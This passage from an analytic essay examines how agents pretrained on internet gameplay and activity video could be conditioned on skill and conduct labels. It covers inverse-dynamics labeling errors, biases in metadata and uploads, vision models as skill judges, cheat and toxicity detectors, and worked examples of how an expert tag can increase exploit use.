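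Researchers could test a skill tag just as simply by training the same agent on the same videos with and without the tag, then requesting high and low skill. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues ran such a test, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* reports no version without the rating. None of this work directly tests a skill or quality tag on an agent pretrained on internet video, though other groups may have done so.

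### Latent actions and the average demonstrator

Morin and colleagues note that other researchers have inferred actions from video to train driving systems, computer-use agents and robots, but their own theory assumes a single expert demonstrator.

Latent actions are attractive for video of people using their hands, where there are no key presses to record. Choi and colleagues cite one such method, LAPA, as evidence that pretraining on latent actions can make robot policies more robust. But one common recipe handles mixed demonstrators worse than ordinary cloning does. In LAPO, the algorithm that Morin and colleagues examine, a policy learns to predict the latent code z for each situation by minimizing the squared error

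‖z − π̃(s)‖²

where π̃(s) is the predicted code. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average. Suppose that a fifth of the people in the videos are experts who reach around a cup, which has the code +1, and the rest are novices who reach over it, with the code −1. The best prediction is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, which may stand for a movement that nobody made. Ordinary cloning would at least choose the expert movement a fifth of the time. A correct expert tag would give +1, so a tag could help more here than in an agent that learns the full distribution.

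Morin and colleagues propose a version of LAPO that doesn't average the codes. It first learns to translate codes into real actions from the small labeled set, uses the translation to label all the video, and then clones the labels as probabilities. They found it did better than the original on their benchmark of 16 video games. The new version would preserve the mixture of experts and novices in the example, so developers could still use a tag to select from that mixture.

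The code may also record things other than the demonstrator's action. In video from a head-mounted camera, for example, the picture changes whenever the person looks around. If skilled workers hold their heads more steadily, a skill tag would partly select for steady filming.

### Errors in inferred actions

An inverse dynamics model can ignore who acted only if every action has its own visible effect. When two actions could have produced the same change, the inverse dynamics model must guess, and the best guess depends on the demonstrator's habits. For a demonstrator of type c,

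h_c(a | s, s′) ∝ π_c(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

where π_c is that person's policy and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to the next situation s′. If only one action could have led to s′, the habits in π_c drop out. Otherwise they decide the answer.

For example, a player can often select an item with either a number key or the mouse wheel. Suppose contractors use the wheel 80% of the time, expert players use the number key 90% of the time, and the switch happens too quickly for the video to show which one they used. A model trained on contractors will infer the wheel 80% of the time, whoever is playing. It will be right 68% of the time for people like the contractors but only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26% of the time for experts. The agent still selects the correct item, but it learns the contractors' method, which may be slower.

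The speed of play may matter more. Baker and colleagues represent play as 20 actions per second, and Choi and colleagues sample YouTube videos at the same rate, so anything a player does within 50 milliseconds merges into a single step. Skilled players tend to act faster, so their play would lose more detail. Beginners probably press more keys that do nothing, and the inverse dynamics model can't detect a key press that has no effect. The inferred actions would then make experts look clumsier than they are and beginners tidier, which would leave a smaller difference for a skill tag to capture. But skilled play may also be more regular and so easier to infer, which would push the errors in the opposite direction.

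Players also use different mouse sensitivity settings, and the same hand movement turns the view further at a higher setting. On Battlefield 6, a shooter that was not in their training data, Choi and colleagues' model at first predicted mouse movements about three times too large. Given a short sample of play labeled with the true actions, it was off by about 7%, but YouTube videos don't come with such a sample.

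Neither team measured accuracy separately for strong and weak players. Baker and colleagues tested their model only on contractors, who needed no previous experience of the game. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy on keyboard actions ranged from 61% in Minecraft to 86% in the arena shooter Brotato. Their main text gives 63% for Battlefield 6, but their results table gives 48% with no examples of the game, 53% with a sample and 59% after fine-tuning, against 62% for a model specialized in one game.

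A low average error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority of players. If 9.4% of inferred key presses were wrong overall and experts made a fifth of the videos, up to 47% of the experts' key presses could be wrong. This would have little effect on an untagged agent, because it mostly imitates the other players. But an agent that always receives the expert tag would learn its behavior from the least accurate labels in the data.

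Morin and colleagues prove that, when unlabeled video is unlimited, the policy's average error is no greater than the inverse dynamics model's average error. The proof applies if the same group of people supplies both the recordings and the video, but not if contractors supply the recordings and strangers supply the video.

The practical evidence is more encouraging for basic skills. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of contractor play, then trained agents by behavioral cloning on the resulting labels. The agents' crafting improved as the contractor data increased to about 100 hours, which would cost about $2,000, and hardly changed beyond that. But gathering wood and crafting planks don't require fast or precise play, so the result doesn't show that such labels are good enough to teach the skills that separate an expert from a competent player.

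### Steering without language

A user can ask a text model for a kind of author that no one labeled. A request for a nurse patiently explaining a diagnosis works because the training text mentions nurses, contains explanations and describes patience, in the same words as the request. Prompts with invented web addresses worked for the same reason.

An agent pretrained only on video and actions has no input that lets a user tell it what to do. Baker and colleagues say their main models can't be asked to do a specific task. A user can change the agent's starting situation or fine-tune it on other data. If the developers trained it with a label, the user can also set that label, but only to values that the training data cover. For example, a user can set AlphaStar's rating input to request a strong player, but not one who takes no risks, unless training also included a label for risk. The agent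 learns what a rating such as 6,200 means only from what the games with that rating had in common.

Examples are another way to steer an agent, since Karvonen's chess model appeared to play at the level of the preceding moves. One could show an agent a few minutes of expert play and let it take over, but it would have to remember what it saw. Most of the *AlphaStar Unplugged* agents had no memory, and Baker and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs used a context of 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Someone also has to record the expert play in the same game and format, which is much more work than writing a sentence.

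A pretrained language model can supply part of what is missing. The model in *D2E* started from one that already handled images and text, and π0.7 receives its quality tags as text. Pretraining gives such a model some representation of what "careful" means before it is trained on any actions. It still has to learn which movements are careful from recordings in which the word and the movements occur together. The caption experiment shows how large the gap between words and movements can be. The language model that encoded the captions had surely been trained on a great deal of text about hunting and flowers, but the agent that received its output did not hunt or pick flowers on request.

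## Labels for skill and conduct in video

A user can ask an agent to act like an expert only if the training data show which clips experts made. In chess and StarCraft, game records provide this information. For most video, developers must rely on whatever metadata comes with the clip or have a person or a model judge the skill it shows.

### Candidate labels

| Label | What it measures | Cost | Likely bias |
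|---|---|---|---|
| Rating or rank on screen | Results over many matches | Low, since software can read it | Wrong if someone else is playing; rare outside games |
| Channel or uploader | Who posted the clip | Almost none | The uploader may not be the person shown |
| Title and captions | What the uploader claims | Almost none | Exaggeration; "for beginners" may describe the viewer |
| View count | Attention | Almost none | Favors entertainment and older videos |
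| Outcome in the clip | The result of one attempt | Moderate, since something must recognize success | Luck, as with other outcome labels |
| Vision model's score | What the model has learned to treat as skill | Computing time for every clip | Depends on the model; often too generous |
| Human annotation | The judges' opinion | High | Judges disagree and see only what the camera shows |

A rank shown on screen is the closest equivalent to AlphaStar's rating input, but it belongs to the account, and someone else may be playing. In *Identify As A Human Does* (2024), a paper on detecting cheaters in shooter games, three experts reviewed 60 players whom a detector had flagged but the records listed as honest. They suspected 15 of *boosting*, in which a stronger player uses someone else's account to raise its rank. The rank is too low for the person playing during boosting and too high for the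 owner afterwards. All 60 players had been flagged, so boosting is presumably much rarer in general.

The channel is the video counterpart of a web domain. *TubeCensus* (2026) lists 106 million YouTube channels with their subscriber counts over time. It estimates that these channels hold between 4.4 and 5.3 billion videos, roughly a third of the site, with an average of 46 each. Wikipedia supplied about one document in 400 in the MeCo text experiments, but an average channel would supply about one video in 100 million, so developers would probably have to group similar channels before a tag could steer a model. Channel profiles may not help much with this. *Assessment of the educational value of robotic‑assisted thoracoscopic pulmonary lobectomy videos* examined 25 recordings of lung surgery and couldn't identify even the country of origin for 60% of them.

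Experts can check a sample of videos against the claims in their titles and captions. Manatakis, Mylonakis and colleagues (2021) did this for gallbladder removal in *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?* They took the 30 most viewed videos that explicitly reported achieving a satisfactory view of the anatomy, a standard safety step, and had three consultants independently score that step.

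View counts are a poor measure of skill. *Web Video in Numbers* (2017) found a median of 3,161 views per YouTube video and a mean of 65,125. The most viewed 0.1% of videos drew about 27% of all views. Music made up about 11% of videos but more than 31% of views. Among the lung surgery recordings, views rose with time online (a correlation of 0.5).

Surgery is a useful test of whether popular videos show safe technique, because experts can score safety from the recording. In *Online videos of robotic-assisted cholecystectomies*, three specialists scored 50 highly watched gallbladder operations, and only four passed. The study had no comparison group of rarely watched videos, so it doesn't show that popular surgeons are worse than others, only that popularity doesn't guarantee safe technique.

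An outcome label can reflect luck, and the outcome may also reveal little about skill. *The Pros and Cons* (Doughty, Mayol-Cuevas and Damen, 2018) collected 100 YouTube videos of each of five everyday tasks, including tying a tie and scrambling eggs. Crowd workers watched pairs of videos and chose the one that showed more skill. A model that saw only the last segment, where the result usually appears, agreed with the workers on 61.0% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. A model that learned which parts of the video to attend to agreed on 81.2%. Varied rooms and camera angles also made the last segments hard to compare. On an older set of videos filmed in uniform settings, a model that saw only the last segment agreed on 76.8%.

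That study also gives an idea of how much work human annotation takes. One hundred videos make 4,950 possible pairs. The researchers had four workers judge each of 40% of the pairs, which is about 7,900 judgments per task. The videos average about three minutes, so labeling about five hours of video would take roughly 400 hours if the workers watched every pair to the end. The workers also often disagreed. The researchers counted a pair only if all four workers agreed, and after inferring further pairs from the agreed ones, they had rankings for 78% of the possible pairs for braiding hair but only 43% for scrambling eggs.

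### Selection in uploaded video

Labels can only sort the clips that people choose to upload. People tend to post successes and spectacular moments, and they edit out the dull parts. Suppose 1,000 people try a risky shortcut that works 10% of the time, and another 1,000 use an ordinary method that works 90% of the time. If people upload every successful shortcut and one in fifty of all other attempts, the shortcut succeeds in 100 of its 118 uploaded clips, or about 85%.

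| | Attempts | Real success rate | Uploaded clips | Success rate in the uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,000 | 10% | 118 | 85% |
| Ordinary method | 1,000 | 90% | 20 | 90% |

An agent that clones the uploads takes the shortcut 86% of the time and succeeds in about 22% of its attempts, while the people in the example succeeded in half of theirs. Conditioning on success hardly changes either rate, because 85% of the successful clips also show the shortcut.

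Editing also hides differences in skill. In the tie-tying videos, Doughty and colleagues found that their model recognized weaker performers mainly by hesitation and repetition, which an editor would cut first. A well-edited beginner may therefore look like an expert, and the edited video is also more likely to lack the recoveries that a cloned policy needs.

I have found no direct measurement of how much uploaders leave out.

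Dataset builders take precautions against it, though. Doughty and colleagues screened the top 400 search results for each task, kept only complete performances with minimal edits, and had workers give each performer a rough grade in advance so that the final set would include enough beginners. Automatic recordings avoid much of the problem, since a game's replay archive stores defeats as well as victories.

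### Judging skill with vision models

If the labels that come with video are weak, a model could grade the performance itself. *Who's Better?* (Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas, 2017) trained networks to rank pairs of videos of tasks such as surgery, drawing and rolling pizza dough. The networks ordered 70% to 83% of pairs correctly across four datasets. These figures and the 81.2% above measure agreement with human judges on pairs that the judges found clear, and each task needed its own training.

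*Ego-Exo4D* (2023) is a dataset of people doing skilled activities, filmed from their own point of view and by cameras around them. It labels a person's overall skill separately from the quality of particular moments in a performance, which a single skill tag could confuse. Each person is rated on four levels, from novice to late expert. Annotators also mark which moments of a performance were good or needed improvement, and they leave a moment unlabeled if it reveals nothing about skill.

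Researchers have tested models on several kinds of judgment:

- Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond More Views*, trained a model to predict the four levels in Ego-Exo4D.
- Pan, Zhang and Bertasius (2025), in *BASKET*, collected 4,477 hours of highlights of 32,232 basketball players and graded each player on 20 skills, such as passing and rebounding. They also ran a simpler test with 11 people, using five skills and three levels.
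- Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ExAct*, wrote 3,521 questions in which a model watches a clip and picks the one expert comment out of five that fits it.
- Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, asked general-purpose models, without further training, whether a person exercising had followed a given guideline, such as keeping the back straight.

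| Test | Chance | Best model | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, four levels | 26.4% | 53.0% | – | – |
| Pan and colleagues, five levels | 20% | 28.5% | – | – |
| Pan and colleagues, three levels | 33.3% | 41% | 43% | 66% |
| Yi and colleagues, five comments | 20% | 44.7% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| Monte e Freitas and colleagues, guideline followed or not | 50% | 57.3% | – | – |

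The 53.0% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always named the most common level would score 32.3%. Dong and colleagues also report a five-run average of 51.0% for their full method, and they call the proficiency labels subjective. *SkillFormer* (2025) reports that the dataset leans toward experts because its creators recruited skilled people.

It is also unclear which camera shows skill best. Dong and colleagues usually got better results from the first-person view alone than from the outside views alone. *SkillMoV* (2026) found that outside views worked best and that adding the first-person view lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. It attributes this to the annotators having judged skill from outside. The first-person view is closer to what an agent will see, but it may not show the posture and footwork that a judge bases the label on.

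Pan and colleagues graded players only against others in the same league and season, so "excellent" in a college league may mean something different from "excellent" in a professional one. Their best model's accuracy fell from 28.5% to 23.1% on leagues that were not in its training data. Internet video covers far more settings than 21 basketball leagues, so a model trained to grade it would often have this problem.

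General-purpose models would be the easiest judges to use because they need no training for each activity. Monte e Freitas and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and large models from the Qwen and InternVL families and found them barely better than chance on most tasks. The models tended to call an exercise correct whatever the video showed, and rephrasing a guideline without changing its meaning shifted their answers. Asking which of two performances was better removes both biases but helped little. On diving, the models chose correctly 52% to 62% of the time. They did much better when the judges' scores for the two performances were far apart, so they might still separate clear beginners from experts. These were off-the-shelf models, and newer or fine-tuned ones may do better. For example, *ProfVLM* (Bianchi, Staiano and Liotta, 2025) trains a small model on expert commentary to give both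 a grade and written feedback, and reports that it beat earlier methods on Ego-Exo4D.

The difficulty may arise partly because vision-language models learn what is in a scene better than what someone is doing with it. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) describes a model that identified objects in first-person video with 74.3% accuracy but actions with only 46.6%. A training method that used deliberately wrong captions raised a variant's action accuracy by 34 points, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

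In the earlier example with experts and novices, a correct expert tag raised the probability of action A from 42% to 90%. If a judge classified people correctly only 57% of the time, experts would have made 25% of the clips it tagged "expert", and the tag would raise the probability of A only to 45%.

### Detecting bad conduct in recordings

The best-studied case is cheating in shooter games, usually with an *aimbot*, software that aims for the player. *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection using Deep learning* (Dhinge, 2026) compared two detectors that read game data such as aim speed and distance to the target. A neural network was 88.6% accurate and wrongly flagged 0.97% of honest play. A simpler decision tree was 96.2% accurate but wrongly flagged 2.68%.

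Even a low false-positive rate produces many false flags when cheating is rare. If 100 of 10,000 clips showed cheating and the neural network caught all of them, it would also flag about 96 honest clips. Companies therefore review flags by hand before banning anyone. *XGuardian* (2026) cut the false-positive rate from 10.1% to 5.9% on replay data but still describes manual review as unavoidable.

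When labels are used for conditioning, missing a cheat is worse than wrongly flagging an honest clip. A wrongly flagged clip only loses its "clean" tag, but a missed cheat puts cheating under the tag that users will request. A detector tuned to avoid false accusations may therefore be badly tuned for labeling training data.

Most detectors also need data that ordinary video lacks, but *Robust Vision-Based Cheat Detection in Competitive Gaming* (2021) used only screen images. Its basic network caught 434 of 1,490 cheating frames and raised 96 false alarms. When also trained to estimate its own uncertainty, the network caught 670 and raised two false alarms, but still missed more than half of the cheating frames.

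*Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) shows that detecting aimbots is much easier for someone who controls the game. Its system places decoys in the game to attract aimbots, and it classified all 40 test matches correctly. The test had only 20 players and one aimbot, and no one can add decoys to existing video.

The records used to train and test detectors contain errors too. In the review that found suspected boosting, the experts also identified 12 cheaters among the 60 supposedly honest players, and the company confirmed and banned all 12.

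*Linguistic Analysis of Toxic Behavior in an Online Video Game* (2014) points out that toxic behavior, unlike cheating, has no clear definition, and that toxic players sometimes don't recognize that their behavior is toxic. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (2015) examined a few million player reports from League of Legends. Players who had experienced the behavior often disagreed with neutral judges about whether it was toxic, and opinions also differed between cultures. Few players reported anything unless the game asked them to.

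*EgoNormia* (2025) tests whether vision-language models can choose the appropriate action in first-person videos of everyday behavior. The models did worse than people, mostly because they failed to identify which social norm applied or, when several did, which mattered most.

### Why conduct is harder to label than toxic text

A toxicity classifier needs little more than the words of a sentence, but a video often lacks some of the information that determines whether an action is acceptable.

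A video may not show which rules apply. Using a programming error to pass through a wall is cheating in a tournament but normal in some speedrunning contests, where players try to finish a game as fast as possible. The video may also not show whether people consented, since a rough tackle between friends who agreed to it can look the same as an assault. The consequences may happen off screen too. When a driver forces a cyclist to brake, the car and its camera have often left the scene before the cyclist falls.

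Video doesn't always show what caused an action. A perfect shot, for example, can look the same whether a person or a program aimed it. An annotator can watch such a clip many times without becoming more certain, so paying for more annotators doesn't always give a better label.

### When skill and bad conduct go together

An exploit is a flaw in a game that players can use to gain an unfair advantage. Suppose 200 experts and 800 novices each contribute one clip, and 30% of the experts and 10% of the novices use an exploit. That makes 60 + 80 = 140 clips with exploits, or 14% of the data. An untagged agent would use the exploit 14% of the time, and an agent that always receives the expert tag would use it 30% of the time, even though every clip's skill label is correct.

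Guidance makes this worse. Experts made 43% of the clips with exploits and 16% of those without. At a guidance strength of β = 3, within the range used for π0.7, the agent uses the exploit 75% of the time.

A second label for conduct fixes the problem if it is accurate. An agent conditioned on both "expert" and "clean" learns from the 140 expert clips without exploits and never uses an exploit. The table shows the effect of mistakes by a detector that assigns the clean tag. In the last three rows, the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the honest clips.

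| What the user asks for | Share of actions that use the exploit |
|---|---|
| No label | 14% |
| Expert | 30% |
| Expert and clean, perfect detector | 0% |
| Expert and clean, detector catches 80% of exploits | 8% |
| Expert and clean, detector catches 50% of exploits | 18% |
| Expert and clean, detector catches 80% of novices' exploits but 50% of experts' | 18% |

With the 50% detector, adding the clean tag still improves on asking for an expert alone, but the agent behaves worse than one with no labels. The detector has to catch about 64% of the experts' exploits for the tagged agent to behave better than the untagged one. The screen-based cheat detector caught 45% of cheating frames after improved training. The last row matters because skilled players may be better at hiding their exploits, and a detector's average accuracy would not show that.

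The result depends on the numbers chosen. If 10% of experts and 15% of novices used the exploit, the untagged share would again be 14%, but asking for an expert would lower it to 10%. The skill label alone would then improve conduct. Whether experts behave better or worse than novices is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between activities.

*Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) analyzes the largest relevant dataset, 207 million records from the shooter game Call of Duty, each covering one player in one match. Software that monitors voice chat had flagged 0.037% of the records as toxic, and more skilled players were slightly more likely to be flagged. The size of the effect is uncertain. The logistic regression implies that the odds of a flag are about 23% higher for each additional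 standard deviation of skill, but the paper gives the coefficient to only one significant digit. The linear regression, as printed, implies an increase of about 3%.

Both regressions control for other factors, such as whether the player is in a group with friends, which is associated with nearly five times the odds of a flag. Conditioning on skill does not control for these factors, so if skilled players play with friends more often, an expert tag would also bring in the behavior associated with group play. The flags cover only English speech, the researchers give no error rate for them, and abusive speech is weak evidence of whether a player uses exploits.

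Morrier and colleagues also found that monitoring players based on the circumstances of the match caught more toxic behavior than monitoring players with a record of it. Conduct may therefore depend heavily on the situation. If so, labeling conduct by clip would work better than labeling it by person or channel.

Labels built from player reports can confuse skill with conduct. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (2014) lists "unskilled player" among the ten categories for reporting a toxic player in League of Legends. Such labels would make novices look worse behaved than they are, which could hide a real tendency for experts to behave badly. To measure how skill and conduct are related, developers would need separate judgments of each for the same sample of clips.
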